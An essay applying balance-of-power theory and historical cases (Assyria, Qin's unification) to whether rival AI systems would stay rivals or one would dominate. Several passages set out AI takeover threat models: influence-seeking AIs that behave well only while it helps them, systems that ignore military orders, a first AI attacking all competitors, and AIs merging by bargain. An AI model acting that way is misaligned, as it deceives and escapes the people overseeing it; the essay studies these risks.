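# Balance-of-power theory and whether rival AI systems would stay rivals

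## What is a multipolar order, and why ask whether one among AI systems would last?

A multipolar order is a system with several independent powers, none of which can impose its will on all the others. Scholars of international relations use the term for three or more states of comparable strength, such as the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe. An order with two such powers is bipolar, as it was during the Cold War. Balance-of-power theory tries to explain how these orders survive, mainly by supposing that states will arm or ally against any state that threatens to dominate. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed these terms to ask whether, if companies and governments build many very capable AI systems, those systems will go on sharing power or one of them will end up with all of it.

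Some predictions of AI catastrophe depend on whether a multipolar order among AI systems would last. In a slow-failure scenario, humans gradually lose control as many AI systems pursue flawed goals or gain influence, without any single system suddenly seizing power. People who expect a fast takeover reply that one system would soon dominate such a world, and that this system is the one to worry about.

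The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one such scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it improves fastest at goals that someone can measure quickly. Companies use it to raise profits, and in time this mostly means manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces use it to reduce complaints, and end up suppressing them. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but a state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Training also produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these behave well for as long as that helps them gain it. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems that remain are too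 sophisticated to remove.

Christiano's story assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI", which he thought less likely the faster progress goes. With a fast enough takeoff, much the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. The story therefore depends on a separate forecast that there will be many AI systems, which a reader can doubt while accepting everything Christiano wrote about the measurable goals they would pursue.

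### Polarity, hegemony and singleton

Polarity is a count of the leading powers. Hegemony concerns control, and a state can be by far the strongest without controlling the others. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, define hegemony as one unit's effective control over the foreign policy of another. On this definition, the useful question is how much of a system a state controls. They also use the historian Adam Watson's scale, which runs from anarchy, where the units have no superior, through hegemony, suzerainty and dominion to a single empire. Hegemony is also used more broadly for the middle of that scale, where one power effectively controls most of the others, which may survive as subordinate units.

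China's relations with its neighbours under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) show how much independence such an arrangement can leave. Korean kings accepted investiture from the Ming emperor, used the Ming calendar and sent regular tribute missions, but they collected their own taxes, commanded their own army and appointed their own officials. The Ming tried direct rule in Vietnam, conquering it in 1407 and making it a province under Chinese administrators, but a revolt drove them out about twenty years later. The dynasty's own position at the top was not secure either. Mongol forces captured a reigning emperor in 1449, and Nurhaci, a frontier chief who had held Ming titles, founded the state whose armies took Beijing in 1644.

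A singleton would be far stronger than this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) explains that such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The Ming court could not prevent all such threats, and it did not exert that kind of control in Korea. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. But a singleton could take different forms, such as a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

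The two literatures use the word "unipolar" differently. In international relations, a unipolar system has one state with no peer, though that state may still fail to get its way. Many scholars described the United States in the 1990s as such a state. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, apply the word to a future that a single artificial superintelligence shapes more or less exclusively, which is close to Bostrom's singleton. Historical evidence that unipolar systems of states are common, or short-lived, would therefore be weak evidence about the outcome in *The Polarity Problem*.

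The last basic term, decisive strategic advantage, also comes from Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an edge, in technology and in other respects, large enough to enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom was thinking of an AI project as the holder, but *Counter considerations on AI arms races* applies the definition to states, in the thesis that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers such an advantage. The holder may not use the advantage, so having it does not necessarily lead to a singleton.

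It is hard to establish, even in hindsight, whether anyone has ever held such an advantage over the whole world. Readers of Bostrom's book argued about the early American monopoly on the atomic bomb in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion that Katja Grace led in 2014. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third said that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of hegemony and destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might take it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have struggled to do so.

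### What exactly is plural?

Grace's remark raises the question of what to count, which the word "multipolar" tends to hide. There may be one or many states with advanced AI, companies building it, models, and running copies of each model, and these four numbers can differ. A model here is a trained set of numerical weights. Its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow, each with its own instructions and task.

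Suppose that a thousand companies in banking, freight and law all hand their decisions to copies of one model, licensed from one developer. The companies compete for customers, and judged by market share, the economy looks healthy and plural. But if the model's goals are flawed, all thousand companies share the flaw. The copies might also act together without exchanging a message, because they respond in the same way to the same situation. Bostrom allowed for a singleton of roughly this kind. He wrote that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and their holders would together count as an agency in the broad sense he intended. On that reading, the thousand companies could be living under something close to a singleton, even though it had not conquered anyone.

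Whether copies of the same AI model are rivals depends largely on their goals. If each copy's only goal is to win contracts for its own employer, copies working for competing employers are rivals even if their weights are identical. But copies that share one goal for the world have nothing important to fight over. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the copies' goals, which counting companies or models does not provide.

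Bostrom noted that a singleton, which has a single power at the top, could still contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. In a milder version, a government takes charge of all the AI companies on its territory and lets them keep competing for customers, so they remain business rivals under one power.

Historians of state systems have also had to decide which actors to count as powers. Kaufman and colleagues ask whether Hezbollah after 1990 was a power in its own right, a part of the Lebanese state or a tool of Syria or Iran. As a rule of thumb, they count groups as international actors if they acted autonomously in dealings between states, especially if they controlled military force. By the same rule, an AI system is part of its developer's power if the developer can switch it off and retrain it, but is a separate power if it holds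 its own resources and can resist being switched off.

This matters for reading Christiano because the units change during his scenario. The rivals are companies and states with AI tools at the start, but by the end the AI systems are themselves the actors, and Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order "and find it is ignored". The world could stay multipolar throughout that change and look much the same to an outside observer.

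Authors in the dispute also differ, often without saying so, on which actors they count as rival powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count autonomous, power-seeking AI systems. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, is about the United States and China and what each would fear if the other reached artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. A narrow gap between the two countries is stronger evidence about the balance between their governments than about whether the AI systems inside either country would remain separate powers.

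### Three ways for plurality to end

One power may outgrow the rest without attacking anybody, as its economy, research or military strength increases until the others can no longer rival it. IAPS stresses that this depends on the size of the gap. The United States would not automatically become supreme by reaching some milestone a week before China. A small lead could widen quickly, however, once one side has automated AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sceptical of decisive advantages, makes a similar distinction. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a competitor that has only today's systems, yet give no such power over one only slightly behind. The paper illustrates this with numbered capability levels, where a decisive advantage might require level 30 against a rival's level 15. Anyone who predicts collapse by this route has to explain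 how a lead of a few months turns into a gap of that size.

Alternatively, one power may disable the rest. It must strike before any of them can protect itself, but it does not have to become much larger than they are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason that the first sufficiently powerful AI would have cause to attack every potential competitor as soon as it could, since any of them might later block its plans. Governments could do the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a state that uses its superintelligence to stop all other AI programmes by force, which would make its dominance permanent. The paper also casts doubt on the victorious state's internal stability, because in the extreme case one person might command millions of superintelligent systems and use them to seize power.

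Rivals may also unite by agreement. Human institutions do this slowly and incompletely, but some theorists think AI systems could do it thoroughly. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced systems to reach agreements that give each at least as much of what it values as it could have won through conflict. In the ideal version, the systems read one another's code, negotiate, and become a single agent by adopting one utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that reflects the bargain. Bostrom suggested a looser union, a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough agents followed it and could check on each other, the rest would have reason to join.

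One of these routes can lead to another. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined AI-managed companies merging to save on coordination costs. Some countries forbid the mergers, while others allow them to gain an edge over other countries. In one country that allows them, a single AI comes to run the whole economy, gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity and turns against it. Christiano replied that merging would compound the risks he had described but not change their broad outline.

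The routes also matter because the change may be irreversible. In the framework of *Paths to singleton*, a multipolar order may persist or may produce a singleton, while a singleton, once achieved, is overwhelmingly likely to last. A multipolar order therefore lasts only if no singleton forms in any year. If the chance of collapse were a constant 5 per cent a year, the order would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. The constant rate is only for illustration, since rivals who survive the early years might build better defences and lower the risk. But two people can agree about the yearly risk and still disagree about whether the order "lasts", because they have different periods in mind. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he set no date. A slow-failure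 scenario requires many systems to coexist only until humans lose control.

### What states and firms can teach about AI

States and firms are the rivals scholars have studied longest, so they are a natural place to look for mechanisms and the conditions under which those mechanisms work. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, for example, argued that a state's power weakens with distance, and that better transport and communications reduce this loss, making conquered territory easier to hold. We should ask about the effect of distance on AI too, though the answer may be unlike anything in history. Does an AI system lose control over its distant parts, as an empire loses control over its provinces, or can it send out copies that remain loyal?

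Even if a historian found that seven in ten state systems had ended under one power, a world of rival AI systems would not necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of ending that way. The figure would depend on which systems the historian included and when each one stopped counting as divided. It would also reflect things peculiar to those states, many of which drew their strength from farmland and none of which could duplicate its government overnight. Scholars built balance-of-power theory on modern European evidence, which Kaufman and colleagues say can support the theory for Europe but cannot confirm it for any other system. If findings from Europe need a separate test before they can be applied to ancient China, they also need one before they can be applied to software, which differs far more from European states.

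Unlike states, firms also compete under a government that forbids them to attack each other. AI systems today belong to companies that answer to courts and regulators, so the record of firms is the better guide as long as the law can constrain those companies. As that constraint weakens in a slow-failure scenario, the record of states becomes more relevant.

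## Why would rivals stop one of their number from dominating?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He thought that states will balance against any state that might dominate them wherever they want to survive and have no government above them. They can produce a balance without any of them wanting one. Even if one state is trying to conquer the rest and each of the others wishes it were in that position, they create a balance by checking the would-be conqueror. Waltz compared this to a market, where competing sellers push prices down although every seller would like them to be higher.

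Waltz also explained why states should behave differently from politicians competing to lead a party. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the others usually hurry to support that candidate, because they will share in the party's success and losing the race does not put them in danger. States that help the strongest power win cannot be sure of sharing in its success or of being safe afterward. Waltz therefore argued that they do better to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them.

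Kaufman and colleagues take their statement of the theory from a review by Jack Levy (2004), who wrote that "hegemonies do not form in multistate systems" because other leading states balance when they perceive the threat of one. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. No authority stands above the states to protect them (anarchy).
2. Each state wants to survive as an independent state.
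3. When one state becomes strong enough to threaten the independence of all, the others recognise the danger.
4. They respond by balancing against it.
5. Their balancing is strong enough, and early enough, to succeed.

Therefore no state achieves lasting hegemony.

Most critics accept that states live under anarchy and want to survive, but doubt that the rest of the theory follows. Levy also noted that some scholars apply the theory to every state system, while others apply it only to states that border one another and have no overseas power to balance for them.

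### What counts as balancing

A state balances internally when it builds up its own strength, as the Soviet Union did after 1945 when it hurried to match the American atomic bomb. It balances externally when it joins an alliance, as Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did in the last coalitions against Napoleon. Waltz's theory also covers emulation, in which states copy whatever made a rival strong. After Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71, other European powers copied Prussia's system of conscription and its general staff, a permanent body of officers who plan wars.

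Kaufman and colleagues count an alliance as balancing only if its members aim to check a potential hegemon. They class a state that sides with the strongest power against a local enemy as bandwagoning, no matter how much it fears that enemy. They also distinguish balancing from its result, since states might balance as the theory predicts and still lose.

Alliances can form in weeks, but they leave each member as weak as before, and members can desert. Armies and factories are more dependable but take years to build. Reforms that strengthen a state tend to hurt somebody inside it, such as landowners who would have to pay a new tax, and those people may be powerful enough to block the reforms. The theory implies that states must adapt or perish, but it doesn't predict which they will do.

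Emulation can prevent hegemony only if it happens early. Robert Gilpin, whose *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) is the main realist alternative to Waltz, agreed that a dominant state's military and economic techniques spread to other states. But in Gilpin's account, this spread mostly weakens a hegemon that has already risen. Waltz's theory requires the techniques to spread while the leader's rivals are still independent.

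### Will states recognise the threat?

Britain and France were slow to act against Germany in the 1930s, though this should have been an easy case for the theory because Germany was powerful and its leader had announced his ambitions. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, recounts a dispute over the reason. Robert G. Kaufman blamed democratic politics, which he argued delays and weakens balancing. Stephen Walt answered that Hitler's intentions were still ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Walt's answer makes the democracies look more reasonable, but it also implies that sensible governments can fail to identify a potential hegemon until it is dangerously strong.

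If every great power would also like to dominate, an alliance against one of them helps another, and states that bring down an old hegemon may allow a new one to emerge. It is often reasonable for a state to side with a strong distant power against a slightly weaker neighbor, but the distant power may be the one that goes on to dominate.

Walt proposed that states respond to threats, and that a state looks threatening if it is powerful, close, well equipped for attack and apparently aggressive. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), he argued that looking at power alone leads to faulty predictions about which side states will choose. During the Cold War, for example, Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States, the stronger superpower, because the Soviet Union was nearer and seemed more likely to attack them.

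Walt's revision explains more alliances, but it gives a weaker guarantee against hegemony. If states balance against whichever power they fear most, a very strong state that is distant and seems friendly could grow with little opposition, and by the time it seemed unfriendly the others might be too weak to resist. Kaufman and colleagues therefore treat Walt's theory as a separate one. To stop one state from dominating a whole system, the others must set aside their local quarrels and oppose the most powerful state.

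The wish to survive is a complicated motive, because governments make the decisions and may care more about staying in office than about their countries' independence. Deborah Larson argued that a weak regime can gain from joining a strong power, which may stop supporting the regime's domestic opponents and start sending it money. Steven David made a similar point about fragile governments in the Third World, which sometimes gave way to a hostile foreign power to deal with a more dangerous enemy at home. Schweller thought Walt had a good reply to both. States with illegitimate rulers and feeble institutions are weak, and Walt already expected weak states to bandwagon.

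### Will they act on it?

Suppose five states all recognise the danger. Stopping the potential hegemon would take 30 units of resources and would be worth 10 units to each state, or 50 in total. If they share the burden equally, each contributes 6 and comes out 4 ahead. But a state that stays out while the other four act gets the full 10 and contributes nothing. All five can reason this way, and none of them would contribute 30 alone for a benefit of 10, so the hegemon may win even though stopping it could have left all five better off.

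The economist Mancur Olson described the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It arises wherever people can enjoy a benefit without helping to provide it. Security against a hegemon is such a benefit, and states free-ride by buck-passing, which means leaving the balancing to others. Critics of Waltz who draw on Olson expect balancing to be slow and inadequate even when no state has misjudged the danger.

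Realists reply that the benefits are not equal, because the potential hegemon is likely to attack its neighbour first. If the neighbour values its safety at 40 units in the example above, it will bear the whole burden of 30 by itself. It can also defend itself more easily than distant states can defend it, because they have to transport their forces. The realist John Mearsheimer used this reasoning to predict that neighbours will balance and that distant states will leave the balancing to them. Strong states also have more reason to balance than weak ones, because a strong state's decision can settle the outcome. A very weak state may hide or join the hegemon, but its choice has little effect on the outcome.

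The reply holds only if the neighbour is strong enough to stop the leader. A state willing to commit 30 units of resources may have only 20. If it expects to lose, it may accept mild hegemony to avoid destruction, and the hegemon's next target then faces a stronger opponent. So differences in geography and strength ease Olson's problem less the further ahead the leader is.

Balancing may also fail because states can profit from a conquest. Schweller argued that both sides of the earlier debate had treated bandwagoning as giving in to threats, when states more often do it to make gains. On his account, states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get what they want, so a state may join the winning side even if nobody has threatened it. Italy entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already close to defeat, hoping for a share of the spoils. Schweller called this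 "predatory buck-passing", since the bandwagoning state leaves most of the fighting to others.

Political leaders have often expected others to behave this way. Schweller quotes Napoleon, who believed his power would fail without new victories, and the American official Dean Acheson, who warned in 1947 that if Greece came under Soviet control, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe.

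Realists argue that bandwagoning is unwise for any major state, because its help makes hegemony more likely and it may be the next to lose its independence. Italy joined Germany, and in 1943 German troops occupied much of the country. The occupation supports the realist argument as advice, but Italy's decision to join Germany counts against it as a prediction. An aspiring hegemon can also give its rivals more reason not to resist. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist who has compared ancient China with early modern Europe, stresses that an expanding state can offer one rival land or money to stay out while it attacks another. It can also bribe officials inside the target state.

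### Does expansion pay?

Gilpin's disagreement with Waltz starts from the costs and benefits of conquest. States expand when they expect to gain more than they spend, and Gilpin thought expansion usually did bring a net gain at first. A larger state can defend each person more cheaply and abolish the tolls its neighbours charged on trade. When its existing land yields diminishing returns, it can keep increasing output by adding land and labour. In agricultural societies, power and wealth came directly from farmland, so a state that took its neighbour's fields became stronger. According to Gilpin, one state after another used these advantages to unify the system around itself, until the rising costs of control caused its decline.

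A defender of Waltz would say that this leaves out resistance. As a state expands, it frightens others, and the alliance they form against it raises the cost of each further conquest. Gilpin also expected costs to rise eventually. The disagreement is over whether they overtake the benefits while enough independent rivals remain to form a balance. That depends partly on how well a government can administer distant territory and draw resources from it, which is outside both theories.

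### A worked example with three powers

Game theorists have asked whether states that cared only about power and survival would preserve one another. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), Niou and Ordeshook assumed that leaders want as many resources as they can get but will not risk their country's survival to get them. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed the theory at greater length in *The Balance of Power* (1989).

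In the basic model, power is a quantity that everyone can see. The side with more of it always wins, so a coalition with more than half of the total can take whatever it likes from the others. States can also give resources away. If three states, A, B and C, have 40, 35 and 25 units, any two can defeat the third.

Waltz would expect B and C to combine against A, the strongest, but A and B could just as well agree to eliminate C and divide its 25 units. Neither would accept a division that left the other with more than 50, because the other could then eliminate it too. The only division safe for both is therefore 50 each, which gives A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 15.

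C can save itself by giving A those 10 units immediately. The shares become 50, 35 and 15. A now has everything it could safely have won in the war, without fighting.

After that, nobody can gain by attacking. B and C together have exactly 50 units and cannot defeat A. A and B could still crush C, but B would again insist that A finish with no more than 50, so A would gain nothing. The same applies to an attack by A and C on B. B cannot seize C alone, because 35 units is less than half of the total. C has secured its safety by giving A two-fifths of its resources. It chose A because A was closest to half, and bringing B up to 50 would have taken 15 units.

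Ordeshook and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. System stability means that no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty. Resource stability means that the distribution of power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. In the example, every state can save itself whether the shares are 40, 35 and 25 or 50, 35 and 15, but only the second distribution also has resource stability. *The Balance of Power* concludes that both kinds of stability are possible, as older writers had argued from intuition.

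But if A has 55 units and the other two states have 25 and 20, an alliance of the weaker two has only 45 units and loses. Giving resources to A only makes it stronger, and A has no need to stop at half because it can already defeat everyone. A wins even if all the premises about wanting to survive, seeing the threat and joining forces are true. Balancing can stop a leader from passing half of the total, but it can't reverse the lead once that has happened.

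Small states can also be defenceless when no single power dominates, because a balance of power protects only the states that others need as allies. If four states have 30, 30, 30 and 10 units, any two of the large states have a majority of 60, while a large state and the small one together have only 40. No coalition needs the small state in order to win, and the small state could not bring any other up to 50 even by giving away everything it has. The large states can divide it among themselves and remain in balance.

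These results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone can measure power exactly. If A's true strength is 52 when its rivals believe it is 50, the resources C gave A have made it strong enough to conquer them both. Unequal growth can have the same effect. If A, at 50, grows by 4 per cent while B and C, with 50 between them, grow by 2 per cent, A will have 52 against their combined 51 and can defeat both. B and C would have reason to attack before this happened, but at 50 against 50 they could not win. The book-length version of the theory adds economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography to deal with problems like these.

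A state may also be unable to hand over much of its power. It can cede a province with its people and factories, but its army's experience and its citizens' loyalty are harder to transfer. And because the outcome of a real war is uncertain, a state with 49 per cent of the resources might gamble on a victory that is impossible in the model.

### When allies can cheat

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled the same problem as a sequence of moves, with no authority to enforce agreements. In Wagner's game, attackers absorb a victim's resources gradually, and states can redirect their forces in the meantime.

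Suppose again that A and B attack C, and that C uses all its strength against B. A meets no resistance and absorbs C's resources quickly. As A nears half of the total resources, B has to switch to defending what is left of C, or A will soon be able to take them both. C survives because its attackers cannot trust each other. How much C has left depends on how quickly A can absorb resources and B can change targets.

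This casts some doubt on the earlier model's result that C can secure its safety with a concession to A. Wagner accepts that C would prefer to make the concession at the start, since it would lose less that way. But the deal has to be completed before B can respond. If B has time to make a counter-offer, B and C will both prefer to join forces against A if A tries to take advantage of C's offer. Two reasonable models of the same three states therefore produce different alliances because they make different assumptions about whether one state can react before another has finished a deal, though C keeps its independence in both.

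Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, even when one state's gain is always another's loss. Contrary to much earlier writing, three is the most stable number in the sense he defines. Among peaceful distributions of power, the more stable ones are unequal, and the three-state example suggests why. If all three states have equal shares, any two can both gain by attacking the third. A state with exactly half the total cannot be beaten and cannot safely gain more. A multipolar order of equally strong members may therefore be less secure than it looks.

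Wagner also concluded that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability. If A and B could commit to splitting C's resources evenly and never attacking each other, C would lose its best protection. Wagner suggested that the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be a real example of allies being unable to stop each other from exploiting a defeated country. The finding challenges the hope that better cooperation would preserve a multipolar order, and it bears on Yudkowsky's expectation that advanced AI systems could make reliable bargains by reading one another's code. Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* later took up the question with its own model, in which no outside body enforces agreements.

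### When wars are uncertain and costly

Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) dropped the assumption that the stronger side always wins. It modelled a state that must choose whether to help the victim, join the attacker or wait when one of two others attacks. In the model, war is costly and its result uncertain, and the survivors then bargain over the spoils according to their strength. Powell found no general tendency to balance.

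A simplified example with the same three states shows why a state might not balance. A, with 40 units, attacks C, with 25, and B has 35. Winning allies divide all 100 units in proportion to their original strength, and the example leaves out the costs of war for now. If B helps C, their side has 60 units against 40. If B joins A, their side has 75 against 25 and is more likely to win, but B must then share the spoils with a stronger partner. If B waits, it faces a winner that has absorbed the loser and holds 65 units.

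| B's choice | B's expected share if the chance of victory is proportional to strength | B's expected share if larger forces have a disproportionate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Help C | 35 | 40 |
| Join A | 35 | 42 |
| Wait | 35 | 22 |

In the middle column, a side with 60 per cent of the fighting strength wins 60 per cent of the time. All three choices leave B with the 35 units it started with, because B's smaller share offsets the stronger side's better odds. In the right-hand column, the odds of victory equal the square of the ratio of forces, so a side twice as strong is four times as likely to win. B then does best by joining the attacker. In the middle column, even small losses from fighting make waiting the best choice, provided B can settle with the winner without another war.

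In this calculation B cares only about its own share, yet it has no particular reason to help the weaker side. The earlier models produced balancing because losing meant certain elimination and a share above half meant certain victory. Without those certainties, a state may rationally accept some risk of being conquered later in return for a better position now. It might still balance if it valued survival far above any gain in territory, as Waltz supposed states do.

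A three-sided contest can be more dangerous than a two-sided one even without uncertainty about who will win. A standard argument about two states is that, because war destroys lives and resources, there is always some settlement both would prefer to fighting. They fail to reach it only if one is hiding information or cannot be trusted to keep its word. Gallop's *More dangerous than dyads* (2016) showed that this argument depends on there being exactly two states. With three, war can be an equilibrium (an outcome that no player can improve on by changing only its own strategy) even without either problem.

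### What happens over the long run

The models so far follow a single crisis. In *Survival of the Weakest* (2022), the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica study where a system ends up after many conflicts. Their model has two societies, each with one unit of land. From time to time, a group in one society attacks the other. If it wins, it holds both units and the system becomes a hegemony. After that, only a successful rebellion by the occupied society restores the balance, and the rebels face an opponent with twice the land.

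In the long run, the share of time the system spends under hegemony depends on how easily it moves from balance to hegemony and back. Suppose, for illustration, that a balance lasts 50 years on average before one side conquers the other, and that a hegemony lasts 500 years on average before a rebellion succeeds. Over a very long period, the system will spend 500 of every 550 years, or about 91 per cent of the time, under hegemony, even though every hegemony eventually falls.

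Levine and Modica add outsiders, which are powers that can interfere with the two societies but are hard for them to attack. A hegemon threatens outsiders more than two quarrelling societies do, so outsiders tend to support a balance between the two. England did this for centuries in the wars between France and the German powers. If strong outsiders shortened the average hegemony in the example to 20 years, the system would spend only about 29 per cent of its time under a hegemon.

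Levine and Modica (2016) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about foreign intervention. If nobody intervenes, peace generally comes after the strong have defeated the weak, but with enough intervention the two sides can live in a "cold peace". In the 2022 model, a society can also have an advantage when defending its own land, and the military technology of the time helps determine whether commercial or military elites run the societies that survive.

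Levine and Modica dispute the idea that military competition naturally produces a balance of power. They argue that without geographical barriers it tends towards hegemony, and that the historical record supports this. They compare their results with two other recent models. In the model by Dziubiński and colleagues (2021), hegemony results when the technology of conflict rewards the richer side. In the model by Bilancini and colleagues (2022), a balance survives only if weaker groups are the ones likely to start conflicts.

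The 2022 model is not a fair test of Waltz, however, because it has just two societies apart from the outsiders. Neither can find an ally among its equals. Its decision-makers also care only about immediate results, so they would not oppose a rival today to prevent its dominance in twenty years. Waltz's states have more potential partners and more foresight. The model is better evidence about what happens when foresight and alliances fail, as Olson and Schweller thought they often would. In that case, the survival of several powers depends on a strong outsider whom the winner cannot reach. A worldwide contest would have no such outsider, unless something other than distance protected one of the powers, such as nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

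## Which has been more common in history, balance or hegemony?

Systems of several states have often ended under one power, with modern Europe the main exception. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Kaufman and colleagues, whose companion book contains the full case studies, write that the outcome was hegemony "over and over again".

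Waltz invited such a test in 1993 when he wrote that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". That claim covers Assyria and ancient China as well as Napoleonic France.

### Eight cases from outside modern Europe

The cases are Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Greek kingdoms at the time of Rome's rise, the states of ancient India, ancient China before its unification, the Roman Republic, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The researchers wanted systems that had not shaped the theory, and most international relations scholars knew little about these.

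They classed a system as balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and as mainly hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. Even the largest empires had independent neighbours. Rome never conquered the Parthians or the larger German tribes, but its world still counts as hierarchical because Rome dominated most of it.

Kaufman and colleagues also counted balancing in the theory's favour even when the hegemon won. They chose this test because it was generous to the theory, which would have failed immediately if they had looked only at who won.

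The eight chapters are not independent trials, however, because two deal with Rome's expansion, two deal with the Greeks, and the same wars appear in more than one chapter. Empires also leave more inscriptions and archives than the peoples who stayed out of them, so a collection of well-documented ancient systems probably contains too many empires. The cases refute the claim that balance always returns, but we cannot use them to estimate how often it does.

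### Assyria

In 853 BCE the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III marched into Syria and fought the combined army of about a dozen states at Qarqar. Its leaders included the kings of Damascus, Hamath and Israel. Shalmaneser's inscriptions record a great victory, but he took neither Damascus nor Hamath, and he had to fight the coalition three more times in the next eight years. The alliance broke up after a usurper seized the throne of Damascus. By 841 Israel was paying tribute to Assyria, and Damascus was fighting alone.

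Assyria could not take much advantage of this. Civil war broke out in the 820s, provincial governors became nearly independent, and the northern kingdom of Urartu grew into a serious rival. A historian who studied only the century after Qarqar would probably think Waltz was right.

Tiglath-Pileser III, who took the Assyrian throne in 745 BC, split up the large provinces so that no governor could challenge him. He expanded the standing army and increasingly annexed rebellious states, where earlier kings had been content with tribute. He also deported conquered peoples to distant parts of the empire, making it harder for them to rebel. In 743 BC he defeated Urartu and its Syrian allies.

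Balancing then failed in a way familiar to Waltz's critics. Damascus and Israel attacked their neighbour Judah in the 730s, probably to force it into an alliance against Assyria. Judah's king, Ahaz, instead bandwagoned with Assyria, the strongest state in the region, paying it to rescue him. Tiglath-Pileser captured Damascus in 732, and Judah became a vassal.

Later Assyrian kings destroyed Israel and invaded Egypt. Babylonia was harder to control. Some kings took its throne themselves and others installed a relative or a local ruler, but the Babylonians kept rebelling, often with help from Elam in what is now south-western Iran. One of these rebellions succeeded, and in 612 BC the Babylonians and the Medes sacked the Assyrian capital, Nineveh. Egypt sent troops to help the Assyrians near the end, presumably because Babylon now looked more dangerous. Assyria had been dominant for about 120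 years.

The coalition at Qarqar shows that ancient states could put aside their quarrels to stop a stronger one. Assyria's neighbours went on resisting after 745, but by then Assyria was much better at keeping what it conquered.

### How Qin conquered China

Ancient China also seemed to fit Waltz's theory for more than three centuries. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* dates the system from 656 BCE, when the state of Qi led a northern alliance against Chu, the main power in the south. Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but it had overextended itself, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. Wei attacked two of its neighbours in the mid-fourth century, and Qi intervened and defeated it both times. When Qi itself tried to dominate, an alliance crushed it in 284.

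Qin, on the western edge of the system, seemed an unlikely conqueror. Between 656 and 357 BCE it started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power, and it had recently lost important territory to Wei. In reforms that began in 356, its rulers replaced aristocratic officials with men chosen on merit, and built an administration that reached down through counties and villages to individual households. They gave land to every registered man and taxed away most of what he produced above subsistence. They also required all men to serve in the military, rewarded success in battle with land and honours, and punished desertion with torture or death.

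Other states, especially Wei, had tried many of these measures, but none had carried them as far. Hui calls them self-strengthening reforms rather than "internal balancing", Waltz's term, which implies that states build up their strength only to defend themselves. After 356, Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers and won 47 of those 51.

Other states formed alliances in response to Qin's attacks only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did too little damage to stop its rise. The other six major states fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin frequently attacked while they were busy.

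It was also hard to tell which state posed the greatest danger. Qi was stronger than Qin until about 288, and Qin helped turn the other states' fear against Qi. In 284 an alliance ruined Qi, the one state that had been a match for Qin. By then Han and Wei had lost their best troops. Zhao could still have resisted, but in 279 it made peace with Qin, which left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu.

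Qin used bribery and deceit to keep its enemies apart. In 312 it was still weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allies. Qin's king promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if it would abandon Qi. Chu agreed but received only six *li*. Its furious king launched two badly planned attacks on Qin, lost both, and surrendered 600 *li* of his own land. Qi did not intervene. In 260, after failing for two years to beat Zhao's army, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have its able commander dismissed, and then won a crushing victory.

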